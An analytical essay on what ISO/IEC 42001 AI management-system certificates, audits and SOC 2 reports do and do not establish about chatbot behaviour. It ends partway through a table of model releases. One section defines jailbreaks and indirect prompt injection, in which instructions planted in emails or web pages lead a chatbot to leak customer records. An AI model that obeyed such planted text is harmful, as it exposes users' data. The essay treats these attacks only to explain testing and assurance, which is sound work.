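# What management-system certifications can and cannot say about AI model behaviour

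## What is certified, tested and claimed

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and reviews by which an organisation directs some part of its work. Organisations have long obtained certificates for the systems they use to manage product quality, environmental impact and information security. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) extended the practice to artificial intelligence by publishing a new standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can ask an independent firm to audit its AI management system (AIMS). If the system passes, the organisation receives a certificate, which it can advertise.

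Suppose a company wants to buy a customer-service chatbot that will have access to customer records, and the vendor's website displays an ISO/IEC 42001 badge. Does the badge help the company judge whether someone could talk the chatbot into giving those records away?

On OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, for example, such a buyer sees a row of badges that includes ISO 42001 next to ISO 27001 (information security), ISO 27701 (privacy) and SOC 2 (a kind of accountant's report). The accompanying text describes an AI management system that covers the company's consumer and business AI products and models. Further down, under another heading, the company mentions adversarial testing of its models without giving a result there. The ISO 42001 certification and the testing are separate and examine different things, though a hurried reader could take them for a single assurance.

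### The certification chain

The certification chain starts with ISO, which writes and publishes standards and makes money by selling them. Its catalogue lists ISO/IEC 17000, the official vocabulary of the field, at 155 Swiss francs (ISO, 2020). ISO does not audit anyone or issue certificates, so a company that calls itself "ISO certified" holds a certificate from another organisation. ISO also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification.

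A certification body is an independent firm, such as BSI, DEKRA or Bureau Veritas, that audits the organisation and decides whether to issue the certificate. An accreditation body checks the certification body. The United States has ANAB, the United Kingdom has UKAS and India has NABCB. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that ANAB had accredited it to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to its accreditation by UKAS and the Dutch body RvA. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* programme requires applicants to meet ISO/IEC 42006, a July 2025 standard that adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for firms that certify management systems. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated is the international body above the national ones. It took over the roles of two older forums on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* page.

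Accreditation is not compulsory. ISO says that a certification body without it may still be reputable, but a buyer then has no outside confirmation of that body's competence. Two certificates with the same standard number can therefore differ in this respect. Buyers can look up accredited certificates in CertSearch, a public database. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the Indian board's checklist for certification bodies, reproduces a rule that a certification body must disclose the status and scope of a client's certificate to anyone who asks. The scope is the activities, units and products that the certificate covers.

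The vendor pays the certification body, which pays the accreditation body. The chatbot's buyer relies on the certificate but hires neither body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015) identifies the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality. In response, the AI-specific rules (ISO, 2025) bar certification bodies from carrying out their clients' internal audits and from giving them advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, but the clients still pay for certification.

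### Certificates, tests and reports

The general term for all this is conformity assessment, which ISO (2020) defines as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. The requirements apply to an object, which may be a product, service, person, system or organisation. A supplier that checks its own product is a first party, a customer that checks it is a second party, and an independent body with no interest in using it is a third party. Certification is a third party's formal statement that the object meets the requirements. By ISO's definition, this statement carries no legal guarantee of its own.

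In its rules for clients' use of its logos, BSI (2022) has one mark for management systems, such as ISO 9001 quality management, and another, the Kitemark, for products, such as carbon monoxide alarms. An alarm manufacturer could hold both. Its ISO 9001 certificate would concern how it runs the business, including how it trains staff, handles complaints and deals with faulty batches. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17021-1* page describes this kind of certification as one means of assurance that an organisation has implemented a system for managing the relevant aspects of its activities, products and services. The Kitemark would concern the alarm itself. In product certification, a third party confirms that a specified product meets specified requirements. According to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), these requirements may be set out in contracts, regulations or specifications.

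Laboratory testing is narrower than either. A laboratory puts alarms in a chamber with a known concentration of gas and times how long they take to sound. The result is a measurement of those units under those conditions. A product certifier may use it to decide whether the alarm model passes, and may also want to know whether next year's units will match those tested.

SOC 2 reports, by contrast, come from certified public accountants. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* mentions the example of a payroll processor, whose clients want to know whether it looks after their data. The processor's management describes its system and asserts in writing that its controls are well designed and work, and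 the accountant gives an opinion on that assertion. According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a type 2 report covers a period of time, includes an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout it, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. A type 1 report covers a single date and does not address whether the controls operated effectively.

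SOC 2 therefore produces a report for a restricted group of readers who know the system, and the report may include unfavourable findings. The accountant DeKock (2024), in *How Do I Communicate My New SOC 2 Report?*, advises companies against the phrase "SOC 2 certified" because no such certificate exists. The reports also vary in quality. One auditor told the *Journal of Accountancy* about reports that were identical except for the client's logo. AICPA states on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC services.

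A SOC 2 report on confidentiality covers only the controls that management has described, though it may sound like what the chatbot buyer needs. If none of those controls guards against manipulation of the chatbot, an accountant could find them all effective while the chatbot remained easy to manipulate. OpenAI says its own SOC 2 examination covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It does not list the scheme's fifth category, processing integrity.

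Certification rules separate management systems from products. Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, a client may not put a management-system mark on a product, its packaging or a laboratory test report, or use it in any way that people could interpret as a sign of product conformity. ISO requires every AIMS certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes and services. The same standard requires certification bodies to hold insurance or an equivalent, and a note to that clause defines the liability as arising from breaches of organisational obligations, not as product liability. The rules are less clear for websites, where a badge usually appears near the product on sale. Bureau Veritas lets clients show its mark on a page about a product made at a certified site, but reminds them that the mark covers the management system and that they may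 have to add a statement about the product.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) distinguishes ISO/IEC 42001, which governs an organisation's processes, from the European Union's AI Act, which attaches duties to particular AI systems and to the companies that supply or use them. Dhiman criticises comparison tables that match the two clause by clause, because they imply that one can substitute for the other. ISO allows a certificate to be used as an input to a separate product scheme, to avoid duplicate tests, but the need for that scheme shows that the certificate alone is not enough to judge a product.

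### Adversarial input and attack success rate

The buyer is worried about people who want the chatbot to misbehave. Adversarial input is anything someone writes or plants to make a model break its rules or act against its user's interests. Ordinary customers also make mistakes and odd requests, but someone who writes adversarial input is looking for failures and can keep trying after many refusals.

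In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the chatbot past its built-in safety rules. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in material the chatbot will read, such as an email, a web page or an uploaded document, and the model follows it as though it were legitimate. The user may be innocent, and SC Media points out that the planted text is often invisible to a human reader. For the chatbot in question, a jailbreak might give one customer another customer's records, while a prompt injection might send the current user's records to an outsider who never used the chatbot.

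Not all security writers use the terms this way. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, from a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, including phishing and the theft of confidential data. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023. SC Media reports that by 2025 OWASP had broadened its account and separated direct from indirect injection. Planted instructions are indirect injection, which is what "prompt injection" means in the rest of this discussion.

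A behavioural test gives a model or AI system inputs and scores what it does. When the inputs are adversarial, the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a stated test that produce the forbidden behaviour:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If testers try 400 times to extract another customer's record from a chatbot and succeed twice, the success rate is 0.5%. That figure depends on which attacks they tried, which version of the chatbot they tested, which safeguards were switched on, and what they counted as a success. It also depends on whether they counted tries or records. A team that allows ten tries at each record and counts the record as lost if any try works will report a higher rate for the same chatbot than a team that counts every try separately.

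### The four claims

Statements about the safety of an AI product often combine claims that need very different evidence. The four claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest, each with an example about the same chatbot.

1. **A process exists.** "The vendor has a written procedure for testing the chatbot for data leaks before each release."
2. **The organisation follows it.** "The vendor carried out that procedure before each of its last six releases and acted on what it found."
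3. **A test of this system gave this result.** "In March, testers made 400 attempts to extract another customer's record from version 4.2, and none succeeded."
4. **This system resists stated attackers to a stated degree.** "Someone with an ordinary customer account and a week to spend has less than a 1% chance of extracting another customer's record from version 4.2."

Claims 1 and 2 are about the vendor, and claims 3 and 4 are about the chatbot. They are ordered by how much of the buyer's question each one answers, but a stronger claim does not presuppose the weaker ones. An outside researcher can establish claim 3 for a chatbot whose vendor has no procedure. Claim 2 guarantees little about the chatbot, because a vendor can comply with a written procedure that asks for only ten half-hearted attempts before each release. Claim 3 also goes out of date sooner, because the March result applies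 to version 4.2, which the vendor may replace in April.

Claim 4 is much stronger than claim 3. Suppose that each attempt on the chatbot has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chatbot would still have a probability of 0.995 to the power of 400, or about 13%, of passing the March test with no successful attacks in 400 attempts. An attacker who made 200 attempts on the same chatbot would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which the calculation ignores. To support claim 4, someone has to specify who the attacker is and what access and how much time they have, and explain why the tests are a good substitute for that attacker.

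Management-system certification is meant to support claims 1 and 2. The introduction to ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes it as an independent demonstration that the system conforms to the requirements, that the organisation has effectively implemented it, and that it "is capable of consistently achieving its stated policy and objectives". If the vendor's stated objective is a chatbot that does not leak, that last part can reasonably be read as evidence about the chatbot. However, the vendor sets its own objectives, within what the standard requires, and ISO makes the client, not the certification body, responsible for achieving the intended results. The evidence is stronger if the objective is a measured leak rate against named attackers than if it is a commitment to responsible AI.

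Vendors and certifiers seldom specify which claim they are making. OpenAI's statement that its models regularly undergo adversarial testing is an example of claim 2, and a buyer would have to find the test reports to get to claim 3. DEKRA's announcement *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) presents certification as a way for customers to demonstrate "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". A buyer may read this as claim 4, though it specifies no attacker or degree of resistance. In the same sentence, DEKRA describes its accreditation as authorising it to assess organisations' AI governance programmes.

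## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate states

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must identify the organisation and its location, the certification body, the standard, the scope, and the certificate's effective and expiry dates. These rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which the NABCB checklist reproduces and the International Accreditation Service's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016) summarises. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the version of the organisation's Statement of Applicability (SoA), which lists the controls the organisation applies or leaves out, with reasons. The certificate does not have to include any test results. What the chatbot's buyer can learn from it therefore depends on what the vendor had to do to conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

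India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in July 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the complete text. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI, so a law firm that uses a chatbot could seek the same certificate as the company that trained the underlying model.

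### Clauses 4 to 10

Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. ISO uses the same clause titles in its other management-system standards, so a company that holds an ISO 27001 certificate will find the layout familiar.

Clause 4 requires the organisation to identify its role (whether it develops, provides or uses AI), who has an interest in its AI systems, and the boundaries of the management system. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out the plans it made under clause 6, and clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, audit itself and report to top management. Clause 10 requires it to correct failures and look for their causes.

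Clause 6, on planning, matters most to the buyer because it covers how the organisation decides which risks it will accept. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses how likely each risk is and how it could affect the organisation, individuals and societies, and compares the result with its criteria. It chooses a response to each risk that needs treatment, and a designated manager approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains. The standard sets no level of risk that every organisation must treat as unacceptable. A note refers readers to two other standards for help in deciding how much risk to take.

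The organisation must also carry out an AI system impact assessment, which covers only the potential consequences for individuals, groups and societies. The organisation has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. For a chatbot that can read customer records, foreseeable misuse would very likely include attempts to extract them. The organisation uses the results in its risk assessment, and repeats both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. The organisation decides which outsiders may see the impact assessment.

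Clause 6 also requires AI objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable" and must take account of applicable requirements. A vendor could meet this requirement by setting a maximum leak rate or a target for the share of staff who have completed a training course.

### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as a measure that maintains or changes a risk, with a note that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. Annex A lists 38 reference controls under nine headings.

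| Heading in Annex A | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Document a policy for developing or using AI |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a way for people to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data resources an AI system uses |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assess and document potential impacts on individuals |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Define and document verification and validation measures |
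| A.7 Data | 5 | Define a process for recording where data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Ensure that people use the system as intended |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among partners and suppliers |

Twenty-five of the 38 direct the organisation to document something. Documents give an auditor something to compare with what staff actually do.

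Organisations do not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. They work out which controls their risk treatments need, compare these with Annex A to check that they have not missed any, and add their own where the list is insufficient. The SoA records the outcome. A company that only uses someone else's chatbot might leave out the control on acquiring data because its risk assessment shows no need for it. An organisation can also justify leaving out a control for one of its AI systems and keeping it for the others.

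Two companies with the same certificate may run different sets of controls. The certificate gives only the version of the Statement of Applicability, so a buyer who wants to know which controls the vendor applies has to ask for the document itself. The standard requires the organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives the organisation considerable discretion.

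ISO/IEC 42006 limits what an organisation can leave out. It requires the certification body to ensure that the client has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, and that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A chatbot vendor that left out the control on verification and validation would have to give its auditors an acceptable reason.

### Testing without a pass mark

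Three of the controls on the AI system life cycle come closest to the behaviour of a model:

- **A.6.2.4, verification and validation.** The organisation defines and documents how it will check the system, and specifies criteria for using those checks.
- **A.6.2.5, deployment.** It documents a deployment plan and ensures that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before release.
- **A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring.** It defines what the running system needs, which should include at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support.

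Annex B offers guidance on each control. For verification and validation, the organisation should consider its testing methods, whether its test data represent the intended use, and what error rates it can accept. It should then evaluate the system against its documented criteria. Organisations may modify this guidance and do not have to explain in the SoA why they followed it or left it out.

Nowhere in the clauses, controls or guidance is there a minimum accuracy, a maximum error rate or a maximum attack success rate. Those figures come from the organisation. The guidance on monitoring illustrates this with the F1 score, a common measure for systems that sort cases into categories:

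F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For a fraud detector, precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent transactions that the detector flags. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72. According to the guidance, an organisation can choose F1 as a suitable metric and then set the value it expects the system to reach. This detector would therefore pass at a bank that expects 0.70 but fail at one that expects 0.80.

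If a system cannot meet its criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage the shortfall in light of the intended use, the performance requirements and how it addresses effects on people. It may improve the system, restrict its use or revise the requirement. The criteria can also include acceptable reasons for missing a target, such as background noise that interferes with speech recognition. That exception is sensible for a speech recogniser, but a chatbot vendor that accepted "unusual input" as a reason would excuse failures on much of what attackers write.

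Under the guidance, organisations should identify security threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), model stealing (copying a model without permission) and model inversion (working out details of the training data from the model). The list is open-ended, but it does not include jailbreaks or prompt injection. Annex C, which suggests possible objectives, describes robustness as the ability to perform about as well on new data as on the training data or data from typical operations, whereas security researchers often use the word to mean resistance to attack.

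### A robustness criterion of the vendor's own

Suppose the chatbot vendor adopts robustness, in the sense given in Annex C, as an objective. The chatbot answered 94% of test questions correctly during development, and the vendor decides that its accuracy on questions from new customers may be at most three percentage points lower. The vendor tests the chatbot on 1,000 such questions. It answers 920 correctly, or 92%, which meets the criterion. The vendor records the result, releases the chatbot and repeats the test every month.

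The vendor has now defined a measure, tested against it, applied a release requirement and set up monitoring, as the three controls require. It can truthfully describe the chatbot as robust in the Annex C sense, even though nobody has tried to extract another customer's record.

An auditor could object that the impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse, which a test made up of ordinary questions ignores. Suppose the vendor responds by setting a maximum attack success rate of 5%. Its testers make 2,000 attempts to extract records and succeed 80 times, a rate of 4%, so the chatbot passes. A competitor with a maximum of 0.1% makes the same 2,000 attempts on its own chatbot and succeeds six times, a rate of 0.3%, so its chatbot fails.

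The competitor's chatbot leaked less than a tenth as often, yet only the competitor missed its own criterion. The competitor could fix the chatbot, limit its access to records, or relax the criterion to 0.5%. Any of these could be consistent with the guidance if the justification is documented, and both companies could hold certificates.

The certificate may still have some connection with behaviour. ISO/IEC 42006 lists "determining that the established AIMS objectives have been achieved" among the audit's objectives. If the vendor had made the 5% limit one of its AI objectives, the auditors would have to satisfy themselves that it had met the limit, using methods that the next section examines. Their conclusion would then concern a test of the chatbot, the subject of claim 3. But the certificate does not have to mention the limit, the attacks or the version tested, so the buyer would need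 the vendor's test records to learn these details.

### What certified organisations may claim

Clause 8.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs the use of certification marks and statements about certification. A company may state on removable packaging or in an accompanying leaflet that it has a certified management system. The statement must name the company, the type of management system, the standard and the certification body, and it must not imply that the product, process or service is certified.

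The certification body's contract must restrict how the client describes its certification in advertising and on websites. The client must agree not to make misleading statements about its certification, imply that the certification body certifies a product, service or process, or suggest that the certificate covers activities outside its scope. If the client breaks these terms, the certification body must act, and can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the breach or go to court. Enforcement therefore falls to a firm that the client pays, although that firm must publish its procedure for handling complaints.

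The rules are harder to apply than they look because the scope on a certificate may name products and services. The statement "Our ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers the chatbot" is true if the chatbot falls within the scope of the management system, but many readers will take it to mean that someone has examined and approved the chatbot.

ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose role Global Accreditation Cooperation has since taken over, addressed the same confusion about ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. According to their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, customers can expect a certified organisation to consistently provide products that meet customer and legal requirements, within the scope of the certificate. The document adds that ISO 9001 sets requirements for the management system, not for the products, and that certification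 does not guarantee that every product will conform. Nor does certification imply that the products are superior or are themselves certified to a standard.

That statement concerns only ISO 9001. Its limits also apply to ISO/IEC 42001, which likewise sets requirements for a management system. Its positive expectation is harder to transfer because it depends on product requirements. A maker of carbon monoxide alarms can test them against a specification for how quickly they must sound. A chatbot vendor has no comparable requirement if neither the buyer nor the law specifies how well the chatbot must resist manipulation. A contract that sets a maximum rate at which the chatbot may leak information gives the vendor a definite target, since the vendor's AI objectives must take account of applicable requirements.

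An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 suggests, without giving evidence, that combining an AI management system with ISO 9001 can greatly strengthen customers' confidence in an organisation or an AI system.

### How four companies describe their certificates

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The first certificates for Anthropic and for Microsoft's Copilot predate ISO/IEC 42006, so they may not have carried its notice about product labelling. The restrictions in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which date from 2015, already applied to those certificates.

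Anthropic (2025) announced its certification on 13 January 2025 in wording that follows the rules most closely. It describes the certificate as one for "our AI management system" and names the certification body, Schellman, and the accreditation body, ANAB. It presents the certificate as independent validation that the company has implemented a framework for managing risk, which amounts to claims 1 and 2. One listed element of the framework, "Rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended", is easier to misread. Anthropic gives no result for this testing, just as OpenAI gives none when it mentions adversarial testing.

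The announcement does not give the certificate's scope, so readers have to go to Anthropic's Trust Center for it. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and directs users of its consumer products elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public register entry dated 21 October 2025, does not give the scope either. Someone with a personal subscription cannot tell from these pages whether the certificate covers that subscription.

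OpenAI gives the broadest scope of the four, covering its consumer and business products and its models, in its roles as AI producer and AI provider. Its description refers to a management system, as the rules require, but says only that the company "maintains" one, whereas the neighbouring entry says that it maintains ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 *certifications*. An organisation can run an AI management system without a certificate, and on this page the word "Certified" appears only in the badge. The page lists these items under the heading "Our accreditations", a term that properly applies to certification bodies, and gives no date or certifier for ISO/IEC 42001.

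OpenAI's other compliance pages do not show whether it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated on 28 July 2026, lists the products covered by each audit programme but does not include ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to the *Trust Portal* also omits it and describes the company's products as certified to ISO 27001 and three related standards. That description conflicts with ISO/IEC 17021-1, which also applies to information-security certificates and bans implying that a product is certified. A buyer should therefore ask to see the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before relying on the badge.

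On its undated compliance page, Google writes that Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app "are certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant". On a plain reading, this means that the products hold the certificate, which clause 8.3 does not allow. The phrase could be shorthand for a management system whose scope includes those products. Google is more careful in the rest of the page, where it acknowledges that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls and refers readers to CertSearch, the public database, for the certificate itself.

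Microsoft's pages differ on whether the product or the company holds the certification. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, Bell (2025) announced on 25 March that Copilot and Copilot Chat had "successfully attained" it. In a post about its work with the accounting firm EY, Microsoft called Copilot one of the few "AI solutions" in the world to have achieved it. Both statements treat the product as the holder. So does the headline of a 17 July post by Microsoft (2025) on Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, but the post's first sentence correctly names Microsoft as the company that achieved certification.

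Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* clearly identifies the certificate's scope as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and states where to find the certificate and the audit report. It also explains that the certificate confirms an independent party has validated how Microsoft applies a framework for managing the risks and opportunities of those products. That explanation fits claims 1 and 2. Elsewhere on the page, however, Microsoft tells customers they can support their own compliance by using "certified AI services".

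News coverage can inflate such claims further. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reported that an auditor had "recertified" Copilot for the second year running, with no non-conformities. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the audits in the first two years after certification are shorter surveillance audits, and recertification comes in the third year. Copilot's first certificate dates from March 2025, so an audit in March 2026 would have been a surveillance audit. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it that, but also reports a "recertification". Collab365 adds that the certificate does not cover the state of any customer's content, permissions or AI agents. The absence of non-conformities means that the auditor found no unmet requirement in the management system, and does not measure how often Copilot makes errors or leaks data.

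Some commentators accept these limits but still think the certificate works as a signal. In an article for CEPA, a policy research centre, Anda Bologa writes that the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent the misuse of Claude. It does give corporate customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI, and Bologa considers that enough to make ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark". This may describe the market correctly, but the phrase suggests a mark of approval for AI products, which the certification rules prohibit.

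### Colorado's repealed defence

According to Dhiman, Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 would have recognised following ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which is a reason to clear a defendant even if the accusation is factually true. The Act would have given the same recognition to following the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

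The Act would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed a recognised framework could cite this as a defence against liability. Such a defence is most useful when a system has already done something wrong, so following the framework counts as evidence of the company's diligence, with no presumption that the system behaved well.

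On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB26-189, which repeals and replaces the Act. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law removes the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the obligation to maintain a risk-management programme and the affirmative defences. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation. The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools materially influence important decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

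## How auditors gather evidence, and how far they can be relied on

Suppose the chatbot vendor with the 5% limit on successful attacks applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Sixty of its employees build, run or oversee the chatbot. The audit will follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the AI-specific additions in ISO/IEC 42006, most of which appear in NABCB's checklist.

### From application to certificate

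In its application, the vendor states the scope it wants, the work it outsources, and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certification body checks that it has auditors competent in this kind of business, and can decline the application. If the chatbot depends on a database that another company operates, the vendor's risk assessment has to cover that connection, even though the certificate does not cover the other company.

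The certification body also asks whether the vendor wants to withhold anything as confidential. Examples in ISO/IEC 42006 include source code, raw data and records of how well controls work, which could cover the results of attack tests. If the certification body decides it can audit the system adequately without the material, the audit goes ahead. Otherwise, the audit has to wait until the vendor grants access.

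In stage 1, auditors examine the design of the management system, mostly on paper. They read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the other documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and judge whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. The Irish certification body NSAI also reviews the scope and the initial design of the Annex A controls at this stage, and discusses any gaps with the client.

In stage 2, the auditors evaluate whether the management system works in practice and whether the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". At the chatbot vendor, they would establish in stage 1 that a procedure for attack tests exists (claim 1), then look in stage 2 for evidence that the testers followed it before each release (claim 2).

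For each nonconformity, the auditors must record which requirement the vendor failed to meet and the evidence. If the vendor once forgot to run its attack test before a release, the auditors would probably classify the lapse as minor. If the vendor had no working way to stop untested releases, they would probably classify that as major, because it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results.

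The certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity before it grants a certificate. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the client's plan to correct it, so a newly certified organisation may still have faults to fix.

Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the recertification audit covers the whole system again. The surveillance audits in between can skip parts of the system, but each must cover complaints, earlier nonconformities, changes, and progress towards the client's objectives. If the lead auditor reaches a positive conclusion after one of these audits, the certification body can keep the certificate in force without a separate decision.

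A vendor has time to tidy its records before a routine audit, because the certification body has to agree the dates with it in advance. The vendor also learns the auditors' names in time to object to any of them. But certification bodies can make unannounced visits to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on a suspension.

### Interviews, observation and records

Clause 9.4.4 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists three methods of obtaining information: interviews, observation of processes and activities, and review of documentation and records. Under the clause, methods "are not limited to" these three.

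At the vendor, an auditor could ask the lead tester how the team chooses its attacks, watch a test session, and read the record of the last full test. The auditor might learn from the interview that the lead tester has never read the procedure. During the session, the auditor might notice that the team counts only complete customer records as leaks and ignores a leaked phone number. The record would show 80 successful attacks in 2,000 attempts, or 4%, which is within the limit, but the auditor would still be relying on the vendor's measurement of its own chatbot.

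Auditors may also attempt some attacks themselves or bring in a technical expert to advise them, but none of the clauses that NABCB reproduces requires anyone on the audit team to test a model. Even when the 5% limit is one of the vendor's AI objectives, the auditors can accept the vendor's own test record as evidence that it met the limit.

An auditor who thinks the vendor's test attacks were too easy can raise a nonconformity only by citing a specific requirement, such as a commitment in the vendor's own procedure to use realistic attacks. Without one, the auditor can record an opportunity for improvement but is not allowed to recommend a specific solution, even if they know which attacks the vendor should have tried. This restriction prevents certification bodies from auditing their own advice.

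### Auditors' qualifications and time

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every auditor to have a university-level education or equivalent and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection. At least one year of work must relate to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems. In the last five years, they must have completed, under supervision, either ten days of auditing or three management-system audits.

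The year of AI work need not involve testing or attacking models, so someone who spent it managing data for a fraud detector would presumably qualify. The standard also lists what audit teams must know, including the AI life cycle, risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias and software development. The list includes information security "if applicable" but not adversarial testing. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system.

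Lead auditors need more experience, which they are supposed to gain under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so when the standard that sets this rule came out in July 2025, so for up to two years after the year of publication, lead auditors can substitute three information-security audits for the three AI ones.

The length of an audit depends mainly on how many people work on AI. Certification bodies have to follow the annex on audit time in ISO/IEC 42006, which the standard's contents list marks as normative (ISO, 2025). The audit firm Sensiba reproduces the figures in *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*. They are given in auditor-days, so two auditors working for five days count as ten.

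| People working on AI | AI producer | AI developer or provider | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Sensiba describes a producer as responsible for the full life cycle of an AI product, from design to deployment. The chatbot vendor fits that description, so with 60 people its audit would take ten auditor-days, or 13 if it also had other roles. In that time the auditors have to cover seven clauses and up to 38 controls, and write their report. Repeating the vendor's 2,000 attack attempts by hand, at five minutes each, would alone take about 21 eight-hour days. Automated attacks would be much quicker, but someone would have to prepare them and check the results.

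Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many interviews and documents an auditor faces, but a poor guide to how much damage an AI system can do, because a ten-person company may serve ten customers or ten million. NSAI says it adjusts the starting figure by a percentage for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive or high-risk uses, and reliance on third parties.

### What a sample can miss

Auditors cannot read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the vendor has 200 records of changes to its chatbot, each of which should show that someone tested the change. Ten are faulty because nobody did the test. An auditor draws ten records at random and would recognise any faulty one among them.

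The chance that the first record is sound is 190/200. If it is, 189 of the remaining 199 are sound, and so on. The chance of drawing ten sound records is therefore:

190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × … × 181/191 ≈ 0.59

The auditor has about a 59% chance of seeing no faulty record, even though the vendor skipped the test for one change in 20. To bring that chance below 5%, the auditor would have to draw 51 records, about a quarter of the total.

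Sampling is less reliable when a single failure matters. If the only untested change let the chatbot read every customer's file, a sample of ten would miss it 95% of the time. An auditor is more likely to find it by looking first at changes to the chatbot's access or safeguards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows this because it requires "appropriate" sampling, which need not be random. The auditor is less likely to find the failure if the vendor's staff choose the records.

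The rules require auditors to tell the client at the closing meeting that they relied on a sample, which introduces uncertainty, and to include a disclaimer saying so in their report. But the report goes to the client, while a buyer usually sees the certificate, which is not required to carry the disclaimer.

### Seven models between two audits

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification on 13 January 2025. The first surveillance audit has to take place within 12 months of the certification decision, so it was due by 13 January 2026 at the latest. According to the company's release announcements, seven new models came out in between:

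| Release date | Models |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
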